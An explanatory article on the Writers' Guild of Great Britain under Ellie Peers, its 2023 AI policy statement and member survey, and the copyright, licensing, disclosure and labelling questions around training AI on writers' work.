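# Ellie Peers and the Writers' Guild of Great Britain's 2023 policy position and member survey on AI

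## The Guild, its General Secretary and the 2023 statement

The Writers' Guild of Great Britain (WGGB) is a trade union for professional writers in the United Kingdom. In July 2023, while film and television writers in the United States were on strike partly over artificial intelligence, the Guild published *Writers and AI: A Policy Position Statement* along with the results of a survey of about 500 members. Most respondents expected AI to reduce their income from writing. The Guild responded with demands on AI developers and the government, chiefly that developers get writers' permission before using their work, pay them for it, disclose what they have used, and label what AI produces. Ellie Peers was the union's General Secretary at the time and still held the post in September 2026.

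### A small union of freelancers

Screenwriters founded the union in 1959 as the Television and Screen Writers' Guild. It took in radio and book writers during the 1960s, adopted its present name in 1966, and now also represents writers in theatre, comedy, poetry, animation and videogames. WGGB's *Annual Return for a Trade Union* for 2025, filed with the official who regulates British unions, lists only 3,046 members at the end of the year, all but 107 of them in Great Britain. The Guild's income that year was about £695,000, nearly all from subscriptions, and it spent about £49,000 more than it took in.

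Under WGGB's *Rule Book* (2023), a writer qualifies for full membership by selling at least one piece of work at or above the Guild's minimum rates, or by earning more than a set amount from non-journalistic writing in one year. Aspiring writers can join as candidate members, who may speak at general meetings but not vote. The lowest subscription for full members, £198 a year, applies to those who earned less than £18,000 from writing in the previous year.

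The members are freelancers, so most of them have no single employer for a union to bargain with. The Guild instead negotiates national agreements with the organisations that commission writing. The main ones in television are with the BBC, ITV and Pact, the trade body for independent producers. The Guild's federation, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), also lists agreements with the National Theatre, the Royal Court and the Royal Shakespeare Company. These agreements set minimum terms for fees, repeat payments, credits and the number of drafts a producer can ask for. Writers and their agents then negotiate for better terms. The rules forbid members to accept less than the agreed rate, even from a company that never signed the agreement.

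The Guild was complaining about one of the gaps in this system before AI became the bigger worry. In written evidence to the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee, WGGB said that the global streaming platforms generally do not use union agreements in Britain. They pay a single "buy-out" fee, whereas British producers have traditionally paid residuals, a share of a programme's later earnings. The Guild has even less leverage over AI developers. They do not commission scripts from its members, so it has no contract with them to renegotiate, and with an income below £700,000 it is poorly placed to take a large technology company to court. This probably partly explains why the Guild aimed so much of its 2023 statement at the government. One of its formal objects is to promote legislation for the benefit of writers, though its rules bar it from affiliating with any political party.

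### Ellie Peers and the office of General Secretary

The general secretary of a British union is its senior official, who typically manages the staff, leads negotiations and speaks for the members in public. At the Guild the post is salaried, and candidates must sign an undertaking not to write professionally during their term in any medium where the Guild makes agreements. A term lasts five years, and a general secretary can serve any number of terms. Members vote by post if more than one candidate is shortlisted, but a sole candidate can take office without a ballot if the Executive Council agrees.

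That council governs the union and is responsible for its policy. Members elect working writers to most of its seats, including one for each craft (television, film, books, games and so on) and one each for Scotland and Wales. The General Secretary sits on it without a vote.

According to Screen Daily, Peers had spent 15 years working for unions including Unison and Unite, and was the Guild's assistant general secretary before becoming acting General Secretary in May 2016, when Bernie Corbett decided to step down. The appointment became permanent in 2017. By then Peers had negotiated the BBC's script agreement for television and online, and had led the talks that won a 75% pay increase for writers working under the Pact television agreement. She had also taken the Guild into a boycott of Project Diamond, the broadcasters' scheme for monitoring diversity, until broadcasters agreed to release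 figures for individual programmes. The Guild under Peers had therefore fought a dispute over disclosure years before questions arose about what was in AI developers' training data.

The 2025 annual return gives the date of Peers's election as 12 September 2025, so a five-year term would run to September 2030. WGGB's campaign page *Writers and AI*, updated on 16 September 2026, lists her as General Secretary and as a speaker on AI at that year's TUC Congress.

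### What training does with a text, and what the law allows

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months generative AI had become a practical concern for professional writers. Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large collections of existing work, a process called training, and then produces text, images or sound.

The developer collects and stores text from web pages, digitised books and other sources. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model begins as a huge set of more or less random numbers. It takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the target, which is the token the writer chose, and shifts the model's numbers slightly to make that token more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative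 natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the writer's token, which is about 3.9 for a probability of 2% and about 0.7 for 50%. The program repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens, and the average error falls.

All this involves copying at several points. Downloading a script makes a copy, cleaning and storing the collection makes more, and the training run loads the text into a computer's memory again. The finished model is a set of numbers. Nobody can simply open it and read the script, although models do sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Lawyers disagree over whether the model itself counts as a copy, but it is much harder to dispute that developers make copies while producing it.

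In the UK, anyone who wants to copy all or a substantial part of a copyrighted work needs the owner's permission unless a copyright exception applies. The exception closest to AI training is section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which Parliament added in 2014. It allows a person who already has lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis, provided that the sole purpose is non-commercial research and that the researcher acknowledges the source where practicable. Publishers cannot override this exception by contract. A university linguist can therefore run software over novels that the library has bought, but a company building a chatbot to sell cannot rely on the section.

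Policymakers call this kind of automated copying and analysis text and data mining (TDM), and in British policy the term has come to include AI training. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) disputes this usage. It collects certain fees on writers' behalf, and Guild members must authorise it to do so. In a position paper, the ALCS argues that mining and the training of generative AI are separate issues, and that the European Union created an "uncertain and contested system" by treating them as one. The distinction matters because if training is just another form of mining, a government can permit it by widening an existing exception.

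In June 2022 the UK's Intellectual Property Office, the government agency responsible for copyright, announced plans for a new copyright exception allowing text and data mining for any purpose, including commercial ones. Developers would still have needed lawful access to the material, so publishers could have kept charging for subscriptions, but rights holders could not have refused the mining or charged separately for it. Creative industry bodies objected, a House of Lords committee urged the government to pause, and in February 2023 the minister George Freeman told MPs that the plan would not go ahead. When the Guild asked five months later for no commercial exception, it was defending existing law against a recently abandoned proposal that might well come back.

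Two other ways of arranging permission recur throughout the dispute. Under an opt-in system, which the Guild calls express permission, a developer may use a work only if the rights holder has agreed beforehand. Under an opt-out system, also known as rights reservation, the developer may use it unless the rights holder has objected in a recognised form. If a radio dramatist has never heard of AI training and has old scripts on a fan website, an opt-in system requires the developer to find the writer and ask, whereas an opt-out system lets the developer use the scripts until the writer learns of the practice, works out how to object and does so in a way that the developer's software can read.

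The EU chose an opt-out system for commercial mining in its 2019 copyright directive. This is a little awkward for the Guild, which told MPs in its evidence that it regretted the UK's decision not to adopt the directive. Its reasons were unrelated to AI. The directive also contains rules to help writers whose work earns far more than expected when they signed their contracts.

WGGB told the committee that scriptwriters have traditionally assigned the rights in their scripts to production companies in exchange for residuals. Under either system, the rights holder whose permission a developer needs may therefore be a producer or streaming platform rather than the scriptwriter.

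### The statement of July 2023

The Guild published its statement ten weeks after the Writers Guild of America went on strike on 2 May 2023. The American union's demands included limits on AI. The strike lasted 148 days, according to *Speaking to the FTC about generative AI*, a statement the screenwriter John August (2023) made to the US Federal Trade Commission on the union's behalf. It directly affected British crews, because US studio-backed productions accounted for 69% of film spending in the UK. In a survey by Bectu, the union for behind-the-scenes workers, more than three quarters of respondents said the American dispute had left them out of work.

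The settlement came in September, too late to influence the British statement. According to Edgar's *Human-first Hollywood*, studios may not use AI to write or rewrite material, may not compel a writer to use it, and must tell writers when material the studios give them is AI-generated. The American union won those terms from the companies that hire its members. The Guild was also asking for control over what developers had already done with its members' work, and for that it needed the government. It complained that the government's AI white paper of March 2023 had "failed to address any issues regarding the rights of content producers".

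Tabbara (2023) reported the statement for the film trade press on 12 July, and TBI Vision's *UK writers call for AI regulation in face of potential job losses* covered it on the day of release. The statement was a policy document setting out the Guild's concerns, the possible benefits it saw, and its recommendations, several of them tied to a survey result. The headline figures were that 65% of respondents thought AI would reduce their writing income and 61% thought it could replace writers in their field. A week later the Writers Guild of Ireland's *Writers and AI* (2023), a short notice to Irish writers, repeated the figures and linked to the document. The Guild meant the recommendations to guide its later lobbying and campaigning, so they are best read as a bargaining position rather than draft law.

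Lesley Gannon, the Deputy General Secretary, commented on the statement for the Guild. TBI Vision and Publishers Weekly both quoted Gannon at length, and neither quoted Peers. Gannon praised "incredible advancements" in AI, but argued that development should not outpace the protections writers rely on to make a living. Gannon also argued that regulation was needed to protect workers' rights and to protect audiences from fraud and misinformation.

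The 2023 text is therefore the union's position, which the Guild adopted under Peers's leadership, and not her personal essay. The rule book that puts the Executive Council in charge of policy dates from November 2023, after the statement, but there is no obvious reason to think the arrangement was different in July. Peers has since spoken about AI in her own name, for instance in comments in Advanced Television's *WGGB welcomes government report on copyright, AI* (2026).

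The Guild was wary of AI but did not ask for a ban. It supported AI that people use in an "ethical, transparent and responsible way", and thought the technology might help writers find new sources of income and detect infringements of their copyright. It also worried about unlicensed use of members' work, fewer jobs, lower pay, unlabelled AI content, a weaker creative industry, and a government doing too little about these problems. In mid-2023 the Guild judged that AI systems could not yet accurately mimic the standard of professional writing but probably would in future, though they would never match the "originality, authenticity, enthusiasm and humanity" of human storytellers. That last prediction is hard to test, but the economic case does not depend on it, because a producer who wants to save money needs only a draft that is good enough. In its evidence to MPs, the Guild described how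 a producer might have AI write the script, then hire a writer to "polish" it for less than an original would have cost.

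## What the survey found and how far later evidence bears it out

### The poll of about 500 members

The Writers' Guild of Great Britain's *WGGB evidence to the CMS Committee Inquiry* gives the exact wording of two forecasts the Guild put to its members in 2023. The 65% in the headlines agreed that "The increased use of AI will reduce my income from writing", and the 61% agreed that "The increased use of AI could replace writers in their craft area." Each figure combines members who "somewhat agreed" with those who "strongly agreed", and the Guild did not tell MPs how large either group was.

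Members who agreed with the income statement, which used "will", were predicting a personal loss, while those who agreed with the replacement statement, which used "could", were only saying that replacement was possible and might have thought it unlikely. The press coverage mostly lost this distinction. TBI Vision reported that 61% "fear" AI might replace jobs in their professions, and the Writers Guild of Ireland reported 65% of respondents as 65% of the Guild's members.

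The other published results concerned policy. 82% of respondents said developers should be transparent about the data they use, 81% wanted a fee when AI systems use writers' work, 80% wanted developers to get permission first, and 59% wanted a new independent regulator. Respondents agreed more about how developers should treat them than about how AI would affect them. At least 16% must have wanted a fee without agreeing that AI would cut their income, since 81% wanted the fee and only 65% expected the cut.

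Later polls found even larger majorities on permission and payment. ALCS's *A Brave New World* reports a survey from the summer of 2024 in which 91% of 13,574 respondents said developers should ask permission and 96% wanted payment even if they received no credit. These respondents were quite unlike the Guild's. Only 40% had writing as their main occupation, and academics outnumbered scriptwriters by about seven to one, though scriptwriters were more concerned than average about AI training (82% against 71%). In the United States, the Authors Guild reported that 90% of writers thought authors should receive compensation for training. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* (2025) reports that 86% of the 332 novelists, literary agents and publishing staff surveyed preferred an opt-in system.

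Majorities this large are not very surprising, since a writer gives up nothing by saying yes to being paid. Support weakened when ALCS asked about something more definite. 81% said they would join a scheme that secured compensation for training, but only 48% said they would be happy to support a licence permitting such training, with 17% against and 35% unsure.

It is hard to judge how well the 2023 poll represents the Guild, because neither TBI Vision nor Publishers Weekly reported a response rate, a margin of error or how the Guild recruited respondents. If the Guild had drawn 500 members at random, the 95% margin of error on the income figure would be 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 500), or about four percentage points. But that margin would not account for bias in who answered. Members probably chose whether to respond, and those worried about AI had more reason to do so, especially during the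 American strike.

If the Guild had roughly 3,000 members in 2023, as it did in 2025, about one in six answered the survey. The 65% who expected to lose income would be about 325 people, or 11% of the membership. The poll is good evidence that several hundred professional writers expected to lose income, but weaker evidence about the membership as a whole, because about 2,500 members didn't answer. It also doesn't show whether the respondents were right.

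### The two outside estimates

The Guild supported its members' forecasts with two published estimates. It told MPs that an early assessment by OpenAI had put the "exposure risk" to poets, lyricists and creative writers at 68.8%, among the highest of any occupation. That figure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), a study of the American labour market by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

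The study starts from O\*NET, an American database that breaks each occupation down into tasks. Human raters judged whether access to a language model would let a person finish a task in half the time or less, with no loss of quality. If ChatGPT or a similar tool was enough by itself, they counted the task as directly exposed. If somebody would first have to build additional software around the model, they put it in a second category. With E1 as the share of an occupation's tasks in the first category and E2 as the share in the second, the study has three measures:

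- α = E1
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- ζ = E1 + E2

The 68.8% figure is the human raters' α score for poets, lyricists and creative writers. The average occupation scored about 14%. O\*NET's separate category of "Writers and Authors" scored 82.5% on β and 100% on ζ.

The 68.8% figure is therefore the share of tasks that a model could speed up, not the chance that a poet will lose work. If all the tasks took equal time, halving the time spent on 68.8% of them would shorten a 40-hour week to about 26 hours. Eloundou and colleagues state that their measure does not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them, and that a high score does not necessarily mean AI can fully automate the tasks. Because the Guild uses the phrase "exposure risk" and immediately afterwards reports that 61% of members thought AI could replace writers, readers may take the figure as the chance of being replaced, which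 the paper does not support.

The number itself is also open to doubt. The raters were the researchers and annotators who had reviewed OpenAI's models, and the paper acknowledges that they did not come from a diverse range of occupations. The researchers also had GPT-4 rate the tasks. Its scores correlated with the human ones at only 0.22 on α, compared with 0.59 on β and 0.65 on ζ. Creative writers are not among the five occupations GPT-4 rated most exposed on any of the three measures.

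How much a writer gains or loses by working faster depends on the contract. A scriptwriter on a fixed fee benefits from finishing early, at least until producers notice and offer less. Eloundou and colleagues suggest that AI might make jobs more precarious before it fully automates them, and their example is "writers becoming freelancers", but the Guild's members are already freelancers.

KPMG's *Generative AI and the UK labour market* (2023) suits the Guild's argument better because it did try to estimate automation. It estimated that AI could automate 43% of the tasks done by authors, writers and translators, the highest share in its list of affected occupations, followed by 26% for programmers. KPMG assumed that AI could automate up to 95% of classification and summary work and around 80% of technical drafting, but it expected much less automation in creative work, where people would still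 have to revise the output repeatedly. Including translators probably raises the 43%, since the raters in the OpenAI study gave interpreters and translators a higher α (76.5%) than creative writers.

KPMG expected new tasks, such as writing prompts and checking output, to offset about half of the displacement, and it foresaw no long-term fall in total employment. This offers scriptwriters little reassurance, because the forecast covers the whole economy and editing machine drafts is the lower-paid "polish" work that the Guild was worried about.

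The two estimates are not really independent, because both apply expert judgement about 2023 technology to the same American task lists. Neither measures what happened to writers' earnings.

### Losses that writers have reported since 2023

Translators and illustrators were among the first to report substantial losses. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, another British union for writers, surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors. It received 787 replies, so at most about 6% of its members took part. According to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024), 36% of the translators and 26% of the illustrators had already lost work because of generative AI, while 43% of the translators and 37% of the illustrators said it had reduced the value of their income.

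For prose writers, the Council's summary covers only expectations. In it, 65% of fiction writers and 57% of non-fiction writers thought generative AI would hurt their future income. The fiction figure happens to match the Guild's. Scriptwriters also took part, but the summary has no separate result for them.

A year later, novelists were reporting losses as well. Clementine Collett, a researcher at Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, surveyed 258 published novelists between February and May 2025, along with agents and publishing staff. In November, the University of Cambridge reported that 39% of the novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to do so in future. Just over half thought AI was likely to eventually replace their work entirely.

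The Guild and Collett asked different people differently worded questions, so the rise from 65% to 85% should not be read as a trend. Elsewhere, though, workers' fears do seem to exceed the harm they have experienced. The QM Centre for Creative Collaboration's *Survey* page describes two online surveys of creative workers in 2024, the first with only 151 replies. The Centre's *Key Findings* reports that respondents expected worse effects than they had experienced so far. Freelancers reported disproportionate harm.

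Some of the income that novelists lost came from freelance copywriting and translation. Most authors cannot live on their books and many rely on this work, which Collett found was becoming scarcer. The median income for a British author was £7,000 in 2022, so losing one regular client could matter a great deal. On its blog, the Institute for the Future of Work, which co-published the research, also attributes lost income to competition from AI-generated books and to AI imitations sold under real authors' names.

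The highest figure for losses comes from 2026 and is the hardest to assess. Creative Boom's *Brave New World* describes a report that several organisations in the Creators' Rights Alliance, including the Society of Authors and the actors' union Equity, published early that year under nearly the same title as the ALCS report. According to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework*, 86% of authors said AI had already reduced their earnings, and 57% said their career was no longer sustainable.

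That 86% is more than double what Cambridge found about a year earlier. Conditions may have worsened quickly, but Publishers Weekly did not report how many authors answered or what they were asked, so the new figure is weak evidence. The figures for translators and illustrators in the same article are identical to those from January 2024, so at least part of the report reuses old data. In 2024, 86% was also the share of respondents who were *concerned* that generative AI devalues human work, though this may be a coincidence.

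All these losses are self-reported, and writers cannot always know why work disappeared. A translator may well find out that a publisher has switched to machine translation, but a scriptwriter whose project stalled in late 2023 could blame AI, the American strike or a broadcaster's budget, and might be wrong. None of the surveys checks the answers against tax returns, royalty statements or commissioning records.

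The £7,000 median is a usable baseline because it largely predates ChatGPT. Repeating that earnings study could show whether incomes fell afterwards. To attribute a fall to AI, researchers would also need to compare writers in heavily affected work, such as copywriting, with writers in less affected work over the same years. For now, the case that AI has cost writers money is fairly strong for translators and plausible for novelists. There is very little evidence for television, theatre and radio writers, who make up much of the Guild's membership.

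### The Guild's predictions about AI writing

The Guild predicted in 2023 that AI would probably come to mimic professional writing accurately. About two years later, AI could do so for short passages of literary prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with 28 writers from leading American postgraduate writing programmes. Writers and models wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Both received the same brief, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of a real passage by that author. The writers earned $75 per piece and had no deadline.

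Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. In one task they chose the better-written passage, and in another the one closer to the author's style. The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro working from the brief alone. They also tested versions of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrow collection of text. To make these, they bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. They then trained a separate version of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They left the original passages that the test was based on out of the training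 data.

The percentages below are the share of comparisons in which readers picked the AI passage.

| Readers and question | AI with the brief alone | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

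The paper's headline results are odds ratios, which look more dramatic than probabilities. Each ratio is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose AI with probability p, this equals (p / (1 − p))². The trained writers' ratio of 8.16 for style therefore corresponds to a probability of about 74%, not a preference of eight to one. The fine-tuned column contains the paper's own estimates, and the other column is calculated from the paper's odds ratios using this formula.

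The trained writers reversed their verdict once the AI was fine-tuned, although their preference for it on quality was modest. General readers already slightly preferred the prompted AI. They also often disagreed with each other, with an agreement score of 0.12 on the quality of the fine-tuned passages, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages, though these readers were self-selected too.

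The cost difference would probably worry a union most. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, while the study's writers would earn $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 does not cover the human work of turning raw output into a coherent book. A leading AI detector caught 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to enforce labelling with software.

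A 450-word passage cannot show whether AI can sustain a plot, and the researchers thought the models of the time could not do so unaided over thousands of words. The test did not include scripts, which require a writer to make dialogue work for actors and structure an hour of television. The human competitors were talented trainees imitating Atwood rather than Atwood herself. But developers have since replaced all three models, so the results more likely understate than overstate what AI can do with a short passage in late 2026. The Guild's first prediction has held up well for short prose but remains largely untested for its members' main work.

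No experiment can confirm the second prediction, that AI would never match the originality, authenticity, enthusiasm and humanity of professional writers, though one could count against it. Originality is the easiest of these qualities to test, because researchers can measure how much stories differ from earlier work and from each other. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite research in which writers who used AI produced less varied stories as a group. Their own experiment does not settle whether AI can match writers' originality, because it rewarded imitation and a human author supplied the outline of each passage. The fine-tuned models did not copy sentences from their training data, but writing new sentences for somebody else's scene shows fairly limited originality.

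"Authenticity" and "humanity" may refer to qualities that readers notice on the page. A blind comparison can test for those, and the fine-tuned passages did well enough to put the Guild's confidence in doubt. But the words may also mean that a person lived through something and chose to write about it. AI lacks that however good its sentences are, and no comparison of texts could show otherwise. Readers can likewise judge whether a passage seems enthusiastic, but they can't tell from the text alone whether anyone felt anything while producing it.

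Readers may still care who wrote a book, and a blind test hides that information. Chakrabarty and colleagues leave open whether readers would still prefer AI writing if they knew its source, and they note that a low price might win buyers over anyway. Responding to the Cambridge findings, the novelist Tracy Chevalier expected readers to buy cheaper AI novels the way they buy machine-made jumpers instead of hand-knitted ones. The novelist Joanne Harris wrote in the foreword pages of the ALCS report that "Quality was never the issue", since some creators were already losing their jobs to AI.

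## What the Guild asked for and how it would work

Publishers Weekly lists seven recommendations the Guild made in 2023, most of them about how developers use writers' work to train AI systems. The Guild wants developers to get express permission, keep logs of their training data, and credit the authors whose work they use. It also wants content and decisions that come from AI to be clearly labelled. It asks the government to set up an AI regulator, refuse any copyright exception for commercial text and data mining, and give writers affordable ways to challenge developers.

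Payment is not on that list. Publishers Weekly and TBI Vision mention it only when reporting that most survey respondents wanted a fee. Being able to refuse permission would also let writers set a price, and the Guild evidently wanted them to be paid, since it opposed an exception partly because developers could then take work "without permission or payment".

Suppose a freelance writer sold a six-part television drama to a British production company in 2015, and its dialogue is now in a training set. This can happen even if nobody published the scripts. For example, The Pile, a public collection of training text that the research group EleutherAI released at the end of 2020, includes a large set of film and television subtitles.

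### Permission, and who can give it

The Guild asked for express permission because developers had already used writers' work without it. According to ALCS's *AI Position Paper*, only 7% of the surveyed authors who knew that developers had trained on their work had agreed to it. Ruling out a commercial exception supports this demand, because a developer covered by an exception would not need permission.

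But the developer may not need this writer's permission. A freelance writer owns the copyright in a new script until a contract transfers it, as contracts with producers often do. If the 2015 contract assigned the whole copyright, the production company can license the scripts for training and the writer has no veto under copyright law. A writer who licensed the scripts only for particular uses keeps the remaining rights. A contract from 2015 is unlikely to mention AI training, so whether the writer can refuse may depend on how broad its wording is.

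Whether a writer earns anything from an AI licence also depends on the payment terms in their contract. A writer with residuals might be able to claim a share of what the producer earns from the licence, if the contract defines the producer's earnings broadly enough, but one who took a single buy-out fee from a streaming platform probably could not. An opt-in law could therefore work as Parliament intended and still leave that writer with nothing from the licence.

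The Creators' Rights Alliance, a coalition of British creators' organisations, proposed a way round this in a letter to AI developers. It asked them to check that the creator has given specific consent when someone else holds the rights. This comes closer to what the Guild wanted, but it goes beyond what copyright law requires. It would also be slow for a series with eight writers, since any one of them could presumably hold up the deal.

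American screenwriters have run into the same difficulty. Fortune (2023) reported that their 2023 settlement did not stop studios training AI on scripts the studios owned, though writers kept the right to argue that this exploited their work. The 2026 agreement went a little further. According to *Know Your Rights*, a guide from the western branch of the American union (WGAW), companies must give the union written notice when they license scripts for AI training, including details of any payment to writers. Notice is much weaker than a veto, but the union at least learns that there is money to bargain over.

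### What contracts can add

A union can ask for a second permission in its contracts, whoever owns the copyright. The Guild belongs to the International Affiliation of Writers Guilds, which agreed a five-point joint position with the Federation of Screenwriters in Europe in 2024, reported in TBI Vision's *European writers duo FSE & IAWG call for AI ‘transparency & accountability’*. Under that position, companies should not use AI in place of writers, and should tell writers when AI-generated material is involved. Developers should train commercial models only on work they have licensed with the writer's "explicit and informed consent". Only humans should hold authors' rights, and writers should be paid fairly when their work is used in AI.

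Payment is therefore an explicit demand here. The federations also wanted their members to use the five points in lobbying, collective bargaining and standard contracts, whereas the Guild addressed its 2023 recommendations mostly to developers and the government.

AI terms are less evident in the Guild's own agreements. BroadwayWorld's *Playwrights Receive Fee Rise and New Digital Rights* (2025) describes in detail the Guild's deal with the Independent Theatre Council, which represents 450 companies, venues and producers. The deal covers fees, credits, recordings and streaming, and the article mentions no AI clause. Film Stories' *BBC*, on the television agreement the Guild renegotiated in 2024, emphasises a 10% pay rise and payment for the use of writers' work on new platforms. The Guild may have won AI terms elsewhere, but pay and digital rights seem to have come first in these two negotiations.

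Other British unions have obtained terms on AI. The Scottish Society of Playwrights negotiated an AI clause with the Federation of Scottish Theatre and the National Theatre of Scotland, which took effect in April 2026. The society's *Protecting your work in the age of A.I* explains that nobody working on a production should put any part of a draft or final script into an AI system without the playwright's explicit written consent, except for access services such as captioning and audio description, where a specialist provider needs the software. Publication of the play is negotiated separately.

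Playwrights must also put a notice on every draft reserving their rights under the EU's copyright directive. Britain never adopted that directive, so the notice is probably more useful as a warning than as a legal bar in a British court. The society describes it as a reservation of rights and a deterrent. The contract binds the theatre but not a developer who finds the script on somebody else's website.

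In November 2026 the actors' union Equity secured collective AI protections for performers in UK film and television (Creamer, 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*). The Guild could not simply borrow the wording, because performers have different concerns from writers, such as digital copies of their faces and voices. But the deal suggests that British producers are willing to bargain over AI.

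### A log the writer could search

The Guild wanted "clear and accessible logs" so that writers could check whether developers had used their work. Without them, the writer of the 2015 drama cannot know whom to sue or ask for a fee.

A training set may contain billions of documents, but the writer would not have to read through a list of them if the developer provided a search tool. Identifying authors is harder, because a subtitle file may give the programme's title without the writer's name, and several websites may hold copies of the same episode. Searching for a distinctive line of dialogue would probably work better.

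A list of individual works has a precedent in a lawsuit settlement. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle an American class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement covers about 480,000 titles, and authors can look theirs up in a public database. Books are easy to list because they have catalogue entries and standard numbers, but the database still weakens the argument that nobody could build a usable log at this scale.

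Developers also object that their choice of data is a trade secret. The EU's AI Act deals with this by requiring less detail. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, and providers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission has had the power to enforce this duty since August 2026, and it supplies a template for the summary. Providers name the main public datasets they used, describe other sources in general terms, and list the most heavily scraped web domains, which for most companies means the top 10% by volume of content.

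The EU has therefore shown that a regulator can write a standard form for disclosure, but it has not tested the kind of log the Guild requested. The drama's writer might learn from a summary that a developer had scraped a large subtitle website, but not whether the scraped material included the drama. If the subtitles came from a small website, the summary might not even list its domain.

As a compromise, developers could give a regulator the full log in confidence and let the public search it one work at a time. This would reveal less than publishing the whole log, although a rival could still learn a lot by running thousands of searches. In September 2026 the Guild was asking supporters on its campaign page to sign a petition for compulsory disclosure of training data, so it evidently did not regard the problem as solved.

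### What the fee might be

The Anthropic settlement pays about $3,000 a book before legal costs. For most trade books, author and publisher split this equally by default, so the author gets about $1,500. The settlement compensates for past copying from pirate libraries and does not license future training. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use under American law. The settlement also covers only books that meet certain conditions, including timely registration with the US Copyright Office, so the writer of a British television drama would get nothing.

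In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some non-fiction authors a voluntary licensing deal with a technology company, which news reports identified as Microsoft. The company would pay $5,000 per title for a three-year licence, split equally between author and publisher, and would use a book only if its author agreed. Each author would therefore earn $2,500 per title, or about $830 a year. That would be a welcome addition to a typical British author's income, but it would not make up for losing a regular client.

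Neither price can be applied directly to television. An hour of drama contains far fewer words than a book, though dialogue by professional writers may be scarcer and more useful to a developer. The Guild's theatre agreement is another possible model for the fee. When a company sells a recording of a play, the writer gets 5% of the original fee plus 8% of net sales. On the 2025/26 minimum of £10,323 for a 70-minute play, the upfront part is about £516. A fixed fee for AI training could work the same way, but a royalty on sales would be much harder to calculate because a chatbot subscription isn't tied to any one script.

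Individual deals suit large publishers, but most writers have too little material for a developer to negotiate with them separately. A collective licence would spare both sides those negotiations. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition's *Copyright and AI Mythbuster* (2025) described one that the ALCS and its counterpart for publishers were developing. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which would run it, told a parliamentary committee that it hoped to launch within a year, according to a transcript published by UK Parliament. The licence would cover only text, and developers could use it for training, fine-tuning, and systems that look up documents while answering a question. A CLA witness described the market as "in its early stages". These plans do not show that any developer has paid.

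Each writer's payment would depend on the size of the pool and the number of people sharing it. If developers paid £10 million a year and the money went equally to 100,000 writers, each would get £100 before administration costs. A scheme could pay more for work that developers used more heavily, but this would again require a log. It would also need a rule for who joins on behalf of a script that a producer owns. A committee of the UK Parliament (2026) gave a separate section of its March report on AI and copyright to ensuring that licensing benefits individual creators and performers.

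### Labels and credit

The Guild also wanted clear labels wherever AI rather than a person had generated content or made a decision. Labelling content fits its concern about protecting audiences from fraud and misinformation. A label on decisions would matter to the drama's writer if, for example, a broadcaster used software to reject new scripts before anyone read them.

Labelling is simple when AI writes the whole script, but harder when a writer reworks an AI draft. Suppose the production company asks AI for a seventh episode in the style of the first six, then pays the writer to revise it. The writer might replace all the dialogue and keep the plot, or keep most of the dialogue and change the ending. A rule that required a label for any use of AI would also apply to spelling corrections, and audiences would soon learn to ignore the label. A threshold avoids that, but somebody then has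 to judge whether a script meets it.

The EU's AI Act mostly does not cover this case. It requires companies that supply generative systems to mark the output in a form that software can detect, except where the system only assists with standard editing. It also requires visible labels on deepfakes, and on published text that informs the public on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Deepfakes in an evidently fictional work need only a discreet disclosure. A drama script is not public-interest information, so the Act does not require anyone to tell viewers that AI drafted it. Under the Act as adopted, these duties start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market longer to add the software-detectable marks.

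Such marks are more practical for images than for scripts, since a writer who retypes or heavily revises a scene can easily remove a mark hidden in the wording. Detection software is not a reliable substitute, since it rarely detected text from the fine-tuned models in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues. A duty on producers to tell writers what material came from AI, as in the American agreement and the federations' joint position, looks easier to enforce, because the producer knows where the draft came from and the union can cite a contract.

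Credit for the authors whose work a system used is probably the hardest demand to meet. A trained model contains no separate compartment for each script. One way to define the influence of a work *z* on an output *y* is to compare two models:

influence of *z* on *y* = log P(*y*, trained with *z*) − log P(*y*, trained without *z*)

Here P is the probability that each model gives to the output. If removing the 2015 drama barely changes the probability of the new episode, the drama had little influence on it. To calculate this influence exactly, the developer would have to train a second model without the drama, and another for every other work it wanted to test. Researchers have approximations that need less computation, but they still need a lot for large models and can be unreliable.

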